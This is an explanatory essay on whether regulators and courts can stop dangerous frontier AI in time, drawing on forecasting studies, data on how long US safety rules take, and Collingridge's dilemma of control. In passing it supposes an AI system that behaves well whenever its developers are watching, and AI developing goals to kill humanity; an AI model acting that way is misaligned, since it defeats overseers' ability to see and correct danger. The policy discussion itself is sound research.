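# Will regulators stop dangerous AI in time? The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

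## The claim that regulators and courts will stop dangerous AI in time

Some people put the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero because they expect regulators and courts to notice a dangerous AI system and stop it before it does lasting damage. They reason that governments control medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and will control AI once it starts to frighten people. This argument may appeal to people partly because they can accept it without a theory of how AI systems work.

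The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of data rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and then find out what it can do, sometimes after the public has started to use it.

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability a person assigns to AI killing a large part of humanity, or all of it, by a stated date. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car accident from thousands of earlier accidents, but AI catastrophe has no such record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it has no dependable theory either, so forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ by orders of magnitude.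 The estimates are still useful here for seeing how much of a person's confidence rests on regulators and how much on something else.

Regulators can act before a product reaches the public, as when an agency bars a company from selling a medicine until trials show that it is safe. This is called ex ante control. Ex post control comes after release and includes fines, recalls and lawsuits. Courts work mostly ex post, because a lawsuit normally needs someone who has suffered a harm. A judge can order a company to stop before harm occurs, but the person asking must usually show that a particular injury is imminent. The prospect of damages also makes companies careful in advance, but only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it owns and no court would exist to award damages after human extinction. "In time" therefore has to mean before harm that nobody can undo, although for most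 products regulation that starts after the first accidents is still useful.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. A warning comes before irreversible harm.
2. Someone with authority learns of the warning and accepts it.
3. They act before the harm.
4. The action still works.

All four steps have to hold, so a person who is 90% sure of each one, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

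Critics of the claim have two standard replies. The first is the pacing problem, the tendency of laws and regulators to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Officials may need years to understand a system and more years to write and enforce a rule, so they may recognise the danger too late or fail to act on a good warning before the harm occurs. The second is the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know its harms, and by the time they do, businesses and habits depend on it and it is hard to change. On this view, even quick officials will rarely have both an early warning and an effective way to act on it.

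### Who relies on the claim, and how heavily

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has the most detailed evidence on this. In April and May 2023 its researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly political and economic events over short periods. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, whom the researchers found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

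Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, forum debate and video calls, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided opinion is more generally.

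The strict definition partly explains why the sceptics' figure is so low. When they were asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, their median rose to 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. A sceptic who gave a figure of 0.12% could therefore still expect regulators to fail badly occasionally.

Most of the written disagreement fell into four areas: whether AI would become capable enough by 2100, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would remain, and how adequately society would respond. Only the last concerns regulators, and there the sceptics made roughly the claim discussed in this section. One, under the alias James, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts once an AI does something bad. Another, Kim, had become more confident of regulation since the arrival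 of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because governments were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues also list among the sceptics' arguments the view that governments usually regulate effectively, though the remark they quote for it came from one of the study's moderators. The moderator pointed out that regulators had slowed down self-driving cars, and expected a clampdown after any "warning shots", early accidents serious enough to alarm people.

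Riley, a participant in the concerned group, answered by citing the Cuban missile crisis and the weak response to climate change, and added, "Regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise." Riley also argued that without coordination, companies would keep taking chances, because each would collect the profit from doing so while everyone shared the risk.

To estimate how much the forecasts depended on regulation, the researchers asked each participant how likely a specified form of AI regulation was by 2030, and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it were adopted. From those answers they calculated the risk if it were not.

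| Median participant | Chance of the regulation by 2030 | Risk by 2100 with it | Risk by 2100 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Concerned group | 36% | 18% | 27.8% |

The sceptics' risk estimates hardly changed in absolute terms, but regulation went with a proportional reduction in estimated risk of roughly a third in both groups (29% and 35%), so their disagreement did not come from different views of how well regulation works. These figures need care, because most participants seem to have imagined a world with such rules, and a government might pass strict rules precisely because AI had become alarming. Still, a similar pattern appears in the shorter forecasts, on which participants spent about ten minutes each. The median sceptic gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the government would require AI models to be tested before release, so the sceptics'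 low estimates of risk did not come from expecting compulsory testing soon. The median concerned participant gave 80%. Neither group's median risk estimate changed with whether testing was required.

The claim alone cannot explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%. Suppose a sceptic agreed with the concerned group about everything except the competence of regulators. To lower the estimate from 20% to 0.12%, the sceptic would have to believe that regulators would prevent at least 99.4% of the catastrophes in that 20%, which requires each of the four steps to hold about 99.85% of the time. Even these figures understate the difficulty, because the concerned group's 20% already allows for some successful regulation.

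Timing explained much more of the disagreement. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Ezra Karger, the institute's research director. He said both groups gave about a 90% chance to "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Rodriguez, the host, concluded that the sceptics' main reason was that they expected things to take longer to go wrong, not that they trusted in good governance.

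That inference seems right as far as it goes, but the two reasons are hard to separate. A regulator with four centuries has time to miss a warning and pass a bad law before passing a better one, but with twenty years it may get only one attempt. Some of the apparent confidence in institutions is probably confidence that AI will develop slowly, and anyone who accepts the sceptics' conclusion while expecting fast progress loses that support for it.

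The claim appears in a less developed form in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, collected the forecasters' written rationales, in which both optimists and pessimists discussed regulation. One team recorded that its optimists expected regulation and control to develop "if/when AI become a risk", while its pessimists doubted that regulation was possible at all. A member of another team could imagine a law against training AI systems to "optimize humans" and hoped to see one, but did not go as far as predicting one. Others thought that people would never give AI control of anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons.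 Against them, one team warned that a developer might reach general intelligence unexpectedly by making a model four times larger, with society unprepared. The expectation that regulation will develop "if/when" AI becomes a risk overlooks this case, because it assumes that some time will pass between AI becoming a risk and the risk getting out of hand.

Well-known sceptics rely on regulators less than one might expect. In one of the study's video calls, a sceptic called Blake recalled a debate between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Blake's account, LeCun thought that developers would build adequate safeguards into existing systems, whereas Russell wanted systems of a different design. LeCun's trust in engineers could be justified even if regulators did nothing, but Blake did not share it. Asked whether the safeguards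 would arrive in time, Blake guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective", yet still put the risk at about 0.2%, reasoning that the world is too complicated to follow anyone's theory of doom.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise that regulators will stop dangerous AI either. Their argument is about how governments may use forecasts. A liberal state, they write, should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. This bears on the second of the four steps because it sets a demanding standard for the warnings that officials ought to accept. Officials who followed it would reject some false alarms but would also accept some true warnings later, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* opens with the worry that concrete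 evidence may come too late. Unreliable forecasts are no reason to relax either, because low estimates such as 0.12% are as open to doubt as high ones such as 20%.

### Why a response to visible danger is likely

The best argument for the claim is that frightening events produce demands for rules, and the study took place while this was happening. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to react. Over the two months, six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the policy response. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement and a slowdown now seemed more possible. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the EU and the US would probably adopt some rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The third, who went from 25% to 20%, had expected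 people to take the risk fairly seriously, and they took it more seriously than that. All this happened without a disaster, but the three were responding to attention and the prospect of rules, and no new rule had yet stopped anything.

They may have been correcting what the researcher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to forecast as if people would not change course to avoid a visible danger. This error is easy to make about AI because a forecaster can extend a chart of model capabilities by ten years, but has no chart of the laws, protests and boycotts those capabilities would provoke, and so leaves them out. Several sceptics in the study similarly said that looking at technical progress alone misleads people about risk.

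This argument is strong against forecasts that ignore how people will respond. It is weaker against the concerned group, whose members expected compulsory testing far more often than the sceptics did and were still worried. It also depends on the danger being visible, and an AI system that behaves well whenever its developers are watching gives people nothing to react to.

Forecasters disagree about what would follow even if the danger were plain. The study asked twice about "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In a version that participants were to study for about an hour, the median was 17%, below the 23% they gave if it did not happen. One plausible reading is that, on reflection,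 they thought such deaths would force governments to act. But that reading is hard to rely on because individual estimates of the chance of extinction after such events varied widely, from 90% for one concerned participant to 6% for another.

### A forecast that rests on other people's worry

James noticed a difficulty with the immune system, which he called the warning paradox. His own forecast of the risk was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high. He expected their worry to make them work on the problem and press for action, which would reduce the risk. He added that their forecasts were perhaps high partly because his was low.

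The low forecast becomes a problem when the people who would demand regulation adopt it. A legislator who hears that the risk is 0.12% because legislators will deal with it has less reason to deal with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if nobody does anything, and that protective effort grows in proportion to the risk people believe in, with a belief of 5% prompting enough effort to remove the danger entirely. If everyone believes 0.12%, effort reaches 2.4% of what is needed and the true risk is about 19.5%. If everyone believes 4%, effort reaches 80% and the true risk is 4%, so the forecast remains accurate when everyone believes it. A low forecast that assumes a strong response can be accurate for one observer and still be useless as a shared assumption.

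This does not refute the sceptics. One forecaster's opinion has very little effect, and governments often respond to accidents and press coverage without consulting a probability. The sceptics in the study were not urging anyone to relax, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The paradox is instead a problem for people who cite the low number as a reason why no new rules are needed.

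### Acting, and acting before irreversible harm

The prediction that regulators will act is separate from the prediction that they will act before irreversible harm, and most of the evidence above supports the first. Public alarm in 2023 and the median sceptic's even odds of regulation by 2030 were both evidence that governments would do something about AI. Riley's remark that rules come years after the first problems is compatible with both predictions. For most technologies that delay is tolerable, because victims sue, an agency investigates, and the next version of the product is safer. But the second prediction has to cover harms that cannot be corrected afterwards.

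A run of smaller accidents could prompt regulators to act before a catastrophe, if the accidents resembled it closely enough to teach officials something and came early enough to leave them time. Courts would also play a part, because damages paid to early victims make carelessness more expensive for every developer. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of escalating warning shots by 2030 was 0.2%, against 9% in the concerned group. That is consistent with trusting regulators if one expects the accidents in a later decade and the danger of catastrophe later still. The sceptics' confidence in regulators therefore depends on a sequence that they did not expect to begin before 2030, with an unknown amount of time between the first deadly accident and the last moment when an order to stop would still have an effect.

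## The pacing problem and why rules arrive late

Researchers have measured how long governments took to write some past safety rules, which gives partial evidence of how long officials would need after a first accident. Many legal scholars who study new technologies expect the wait to be too long because of the pacing problem.

Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, says in *The Laws of Disruption* that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The blog Technology Liberation Front, which campaigns to keep politicians away from the internet, quotes the line to dispute it. Taken literally, the line implies that the law could not escape the problem by starting earlier, because a quantity that keeps doubling eventually overtakes one that grows by fixed steps, however large the slower one's lead. But nobody has a unit that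 measures both technology and law, so the line works better as a description than as a forecast.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays that make the case in more detail. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues that computing power and knowledge of genes have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. He adds that a law can arrive on time and still go out of date. The US Congress tied its deadlines for cleaning up ozone pollution to one ozone standard, in a statute that also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise that standard periodically. Once the EPA revised it, enforcing the deadlines as written would have been absurd.

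### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time between the start of a harm and its effective control. It has four parts, much like the delay economists describe between a recession and the effect of an interest rate cut.

The recognition lag lasts until someone with authority accepts that the harm is real. Missing data prolong it, especially when the manufacturer holds the best data. Contested science also prolongs it, because officials who expect a lawsuit wait for evidence that will hold up in court. The decision lag runs from that point to a binding rule, statute or judgment. Much of it is procedure, and companies can use the time to lobby. The implementation lag lasts until companies comply. They may sue first, and legislators often phase duties in, as the EU did with its AI Act. An effect lag follows, because a seller's compliance doesn't change the products people already own.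 A developer that withdraws an AI model from its website cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

A lawsuit can also send an agency back to an earlier stage. After courts twice ruled against the first American workplace standards for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, the agency responsible took seven years to issue a permanent one.

### How long American rules take

That agency is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). They took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds for construction workers, took 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA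 published a proposal. These figures leave out the recognition lag before OSHA announced anything. They also leave out unfinished rules, such as a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, which OSHA had been working on since 1997.

The auditors interviewed officials and outside experts, who blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and demanding courts. Judges had ruled that OSHA must show, industry by industry, that employers can afford a standard and have the technology to meet it. Its staff gather this evidence by visiting workplaces, generally only with the employer's permission. Defeats in court had also made the agency hesitant, with some reason. The fastest of the 58 standards, a 1989 update of the limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, took 15 months, and a court later struck down the whole standard.

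OSHA can also issue emergency standards without the usual procedure, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983, because it found the legally required evidence too hard to assemble. An emergency power shortens the decision lag only when officials have proof of the danger.

According to testimony before the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour law, federal accident investigators urged OSHA to write a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years later, OSHA was still working through its procedures when sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people.

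Two of GAO's findings suggest that long delays are not inevitable. OSHA's standards took 70 months on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so the agency was slow throughout but did not keep getting slower. The nine standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court took about 55 months, compared with about 100 for the rest. The timetables probably do not explain the whole difference, since Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedure and may have chosen subjects on which a rule was nearly ready.

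OSHA takes 50% longer than the EPA to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade-press account of a Senate hearing. The wider evidence comes mainly from Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who tested the belief, common among American legal scholars, that since the mid-1970s the courts, Congress and the White House have burdened rule-making with so much procedure that it has "ossified". *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared rules the Department of the Interior proposed up to 1975 with those it proposed later. It covered rules put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990, 2,718 of which became final.

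Rule-making slowed. The department finished about 90% of its earlier proposals within a year, but only 65% of the later ones. It still finished about 90% of the later ones within two years, and fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. The share of proposals that became rules fell only slightly, from 89% to 88%, and yearly output rose by more than half. The public also benefited from the extra time. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials now had to answer the comments they received.

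Studies of the whole federal government point the same way. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) summarises a chapter by the Yackees, who found a median of 12 months from proposal to final rule. About one rule in ten took more than three years, and agency medians ranged from 3 months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to 24 at the Food and Drug Administration. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that extra procedure was associated with faster completion, except among proposals that had already dragged on. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who reviewed the study in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), reports their guess that this is because agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House budget office will check. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural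 constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, whose answers suggest that state agencies still issue many rules.

Richard Pierce, one of the scholars whose view the Yackees tested, objects in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that they measure time only from the proposal, when much of the work is already done. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, in which the agency spent about four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. He also says that nobody thinks routine rules are slow, and admits that he and others had stated their claim too broadly, since it concerns only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes.

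Pierce is right to count the time before a proposal, and OSHA's 54 months at that stage support him. He goes too far when he applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules took six to eight years, because the EPA rules dealt with toxic air pollution and many of Interior's were much simpler. The evidence on high-stakes rules is mixed. The Yackees found that agencies completed half of the rules important enough for White House review within a year of proposal. But *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that economically significant rules took 41% longer than average, and 4.4 years when the agency first asked the public whether to propose a rule at all.

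A binding rule on frontier AI would be expensive and disputed, so the slower figures are the better guide. They may still be too low, because these studies all measured agencies that already had the legal power to act. Where no agency has that power, a legislature has to grant it first. To show what unhindered regulators can do, Pierce cites a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review its decisions, and he praises it for doing what was needed within five years.

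### What a delay costs while the harm is growing

Whether five years is a long time depends on how fast the harm spreads. If the number of people exposed doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of L months.

| Regulatory lag | Exposure doubles every 12 months | Exposure doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 32,768 times |
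| 7 years 9 months (OSHA's average) | about 215 times | about 10 million times |

The largest figure is impossible for most products, since a product that began with 100,000 users would end up with a trillion. Growth stops when there is no one left to reach, so a figure that large means the rule would arrive after the harm had reached everyone it was going to reach.

Each doubling period cut from the lag halves the final exposure. OSHA's standards with timetables arrived about 45 months sooner than those without, and for a harm that doubles every year, saving that much time would cut final exposure to about a thirteenth. If the damage done each month is proportional to exposure, more than half of all the damage over a five-year lag with yearly doubling happens in the last year. A company that holds up a finished rule in court for a year therefore delays it when each month does the most damage.

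No such doubling time exists for harm from AI because nobody has a reliable count of the harm, so researchers have measured ability instead. METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. That same month METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached, so it is uncertain whether the pace has held since then.

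Harm from AI does not necessarily grow in proportion to ability. A model that can finish tasks twice as long does not injure twice as many people, and may injure nobody, because the harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. Harm could also rise suddenly, because a model that can carry out nine tenths of a cyberattack may do no damage, while its successor can complete the attack. The 32,768 in the table is therefore not a forecast about AI.

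If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow about eightfold during a year spent writing a rule. A rule that lists what current models can do would then be out of date the day it took effect. The ozone deadlines had a similar problem, because they depended on a standard that the EPA was going to replace.

### Whether the law has to keep up

The blog Technology Liberation Front argues that the picture of a race wrongly treats technology as an outside force acting on society, even though companies design products for their own purposes and customers decide whether to use them. It cites the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technology. If he is right, technology cannot spread faster than society can adapt to it.

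This is a fair correction of Downes, but Hanson's limit protects mainly the people who adopt the technology. Someone who buys a product has adapted to its benefits, but that does not help a neighbour who bears the risk. A frontier model might also cause damage during testing, before any customer had adopted it. The objection also implies that if companies set the pace, governments can slow them down. Where the law forbids selling a product until an agency approves it, a slow agency delays the product while the public stays protected.

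Others reply that most of the necessary law already exists. Dickinson's 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the old general rules on injury, contract, property and crime can govern new technology as they stand. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat pensioners, for example, has committed fraud. For harms of this kind, prosecutors can bring charges without waiting for an AI statute, though the case will still take time to reach trial.

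In a chapter of the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses examines when technology needs rules of its own. Lawmakers come under pressure to write such rules whenever a technology is new, but newness alone is a weak reason. They have a better reason when nobody can tell how the existing law applies, or when it applies in a way that its makers did not intend. Special rules also leave gaps, add the expense of running a second legal regime, are written as if the technology will not change, and can unfairly favour small groups. Bennett Moses therefore wants lawmakers to decide case by case, and often the existing law will be enough.

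Her point fails when the old law depends on something that the new danger takes away. Injury law, for example, needs someone who can sue and a cause that a court can trace, and an AI catastrophe might leave neither. General law also does little to reveal dangers before they cause harm. A judge hearing a fraud case learns what happened to the victims, but nobody has to tell the judge what a developer found while testing an unreleased model. Existing law is therefore strongest against frequent, limited and visible harms, and weakest against the catastrophes people fear from frontier models.

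Dickinson goes further and says that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. He argues that people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and he traces this pattern through novels, comic books, radio and video games. Early rules can also favour large companies that can afford to obey them. After Mississippi required social-media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and its rival Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson adds that ossified agencies would struggle to correct a bad rule. The Yackees' figures weaken that last argument when it is applied to ordinary rules, but less so for costly and disputed ones.

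Dickinson's examples are mostly cases in which people were too afraid and waiting did little harm. They show that panics happen, but not how often fears of new technology turned out to be right. He would rather let judges build up the law one case at a time. This is a good way to learn from harms that a society can survive, since officials who wait will know more. But it requires a series of cases, and there would be no second case after an extinction.

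Companies and professions can also move faster than governments by adopting soft law, meaning codes, standards and promises that no court enforces. Brian Rappert, another contributor to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, draws on British efforts to write codes of conduct to keep biological research from being used in weapons. He found that codes mostly described what practitioners already did, although discussing them raised awareness and helped people coordinate. So such codes will do least where safety requires people to change their behaviour.

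Soft law works better when officials can make it binding. The 1970 act that created OSHA required it to turn existing industry standards into enforceable rules within two years, without the usual procedure. By 2012, hundreds of OSHA's requirements still drew on about 200 of those standards. AI developers and engineers could draft standards now for a future regulator to adopt in the same way. But the act did not explicitly require OSHA to keep the borrowed standards current, and the vast majority had not changed since adoption, even though new machinery had been introduced over the decades.

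Legislators can force a review by giving a law an expiry date. In the same volume, Lyn Gaudet and Marchant warn that lawmakers often renew such laws without much thought. They also describe a quicker American procedure, the direct final rule, in which an agency puts a rule into effect without first inviting comments. The agency has to withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so a single AI developer could block a rule on frontier models with one adverse comment.

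## The Collingridge dilemma

A government that could write and enforce a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still have to know what the law should forbid. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments usually learn this only after the technology has become expensive to change.

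### The argument, premise by premise

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and can still change it. He thought that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time.

The information problem comes first. While a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. That wording allows for early suspicions, including correct ones. But officials lack evidence strong enough to overrule the people who want to build and buy the product, because its effects depend on how many people will use it and for what. The control problem comes later, when the effects are clear but changing the technology has become slow and costly.

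In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air, oil supplies or social life. Today the effects are obvious, but changing how a whole country travels is an enormous job.

Croy also rewrites the argument as a formal dilemma. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is slow and expensive. Control is impossible at the early stage and not feasible at the late one, so it is always either impossible or not feasible.

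This argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Forecasters reject the claim that early prediction is hopeless. Collingridge thought they would fail, and instead disputed the claim that late change has to be expensive. Croy denies that every technology is at either the early or the late stage.

Croy's conclusion is also stronger than Collingridge's, which was that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible". Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares several decades of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that experience clearly refutes the stronger claim, that control is completely futile, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

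### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge's main explanation for the control problem was entrenchment, the process by which other products, investments and habits come to depend on a technology. Oil companies build refineries and filling stations for cars, and families buy houses they can reach only by driving. Each decision makes sense for whoever makes it, but together they mean that a government can no longer change the car without also changing the refineries and the suburbs. Changing the car therefore becomes more expensive even if the car itself stays the same.

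Collingridge also studied scale. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the signs of scale he looked for: a long lead time (the wait between the decision to build and the first use), large units, heavy capital spending and a need for specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise flats assembled from standard parts, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects can be cheap per unit of output once they are running, but if building them was a mistake, society learns this late and pays heavily to undo it. For example, the owner of a power station that takes ten years to build has to guess demand ten years ahead and cannot check the guess until the money is spent.

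He also used electricity to illustrate what he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand then rises as the planners predicted, so checking the forecast against the results would reveal no error. The next large station looks prudent, while small local generators and energy saving look risky.

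Competition also makes a technology hard to change. When firms or countries all expect the same technology to win, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives, so no substitute is ready when its faults appear. Collingridge also blamed the dogmatism of experts, many of whom worked for the organisations that had commissioned the technology. A single expert could dominate a field, as Kehoe did in the 1930s, when his research became the basis for a mistaken threshold for safe exposure to lead.

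### Decisions that people can undo

"Responsible innovation" is a movement that wants researchers and the public to consider a technology's effects while it is still developing. Genus and Stirling reviewed how scholars of responsible innovation use Collingridge's work and found that they often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

The rest is mainly his remedy, which he did not base on better forecasts. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people cannot avoid error, and concluded that they should prepare to correct it. He wanted them to prefer corrigible decisions. A decision is highly corrigible if, supposing it turns out to be a mistake, it passes three tests:

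1. People can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply.
2. The mistake does only a little damage.
3. People can repair the damage quickly and at little expense.

Collingridge equated choosing corrigible decisions with choosing systems that are easy to control, or keeping future options open. In practice this meant using many small units rather than a few large ones, and developing several technologies so that no country relied on just one. Where nobody could tell what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. He also thought somebody had to keep watching for errors, even in entrenched technologies. He even said that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

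Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy bases his main objection on this. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or the damage from correcting it late. Without those estimates, a developer cannot decide how much flexibility to pay for. Croy adds that people in a hurry, such as those looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose the less flexible option.

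The objection is right about how much to spend on flexibility, but it is less of a problem for judging which option is easier to undo. Collingridge answered that a person can judge flexibility by looking at the system itself, without knowing what it will encounter. A city council can tell that twenty hired buses are easier to give up than a new underground line, whatever goes wrong with either. It needs a forecast only to decide whether the buses are worth their extra cost. Croy concedes most of what Collingridge needs by proposing that developers always include some corrigible options among those they pursue.

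### Slow technologies that stick and fast ones that do not

The dilemma and the pacing problem often occur together, but each can occur alone. The additive in leaded petrol stayed much the same for decades, so lawmakers did not have to keep up with a changing technology. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the harm would grow gradually, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Refineries and engines still came to depend on lead. Collingridge knew the case because he supervised a thesis by McEvoy (1979) on removing lead from American petrol.

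A map service that runs on its owner's computers might change every week. No agency could write rules that fast, so the pacing problem is severe. But if an update sends lorries down narrow lanes, the owner can restore last week's version within the hour. The law's slowness does little harm here because the mistake is easy to find and undo.

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy who opposes most advance regulation, disagrees. He sees the dilemma as in a sense the pacing problem restated, with more stress on how society comes to depend on a technology. He also thinks it implies a solution, which is to control new technologies before they spread. He links this to the precautionary principle, which he understands as holding back an innovation until its developers can prove it will do no harm.

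Thierer's first claim fails because of cases like leaded petrol, and because even a government that could legislate overnight would face the dilemma. His second claim is partly right, since someone who knows only the dilemma may well conclude that the government should step in early, and many who cite it do. But Collingridge denied that anyone could predict the effects, so he could not have asked developers to prove their products safe in advance, and instead wanted them to go ahead in ways that would let them stop.

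For some technologies, precaution and corrigibility still lead to nearly the same result. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. That goes too far for the map service, which meets the criteria easily, but it is a fair warning about large dams, which engineers cannot build in cheap, reversible steps. Collingridge would often have rejected such dams, which for the developer has the same effect as a refusal on precautionary grounds.

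### A true dilemma or a trade-off

A true dilemma has no good moment to act, whereas a trade-off may include a period when people know enough and change is still affordable. Which one regulators face depends on whether knowledge grows faster than the cost of change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is in fact harmful, the harm will cost society 100 if nobody acts, and changing the technology would prevent all of it.

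| Years after launch | Chance of harm, on the evidence so far | Expected harm that a change prevents | Cost of changing the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 30% | 30 | 20 |
| 15 | 95% | 95 | 150 |

A change is worthwhile in year 5, but not in year 1, when the evidence is too weak to justify the cost, or in year 15, when the cost is too high even though hardly anyone doubts the harm. If the figures rise steadily between the years shown, a change is worthwhile from about year 2 to the middle of year 7. This period would disappear if dependence grew fast enough to keep the cost in the last column above the figure beside it throughout.

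The pacing problem matters because officials have to finish their work within that period. Auditors found that American workplace safety standards took nearly eight years on average. An agency that started when the period opened and took that long would finish about three years after it closed. The dilemma and slow procedure can therefore prevent control together even when neither would do so alone. Collingridge's remedy would lower the figures in the last column. If changing the technology cost only 10 in every year, the useful period would open at about the same time and never close.

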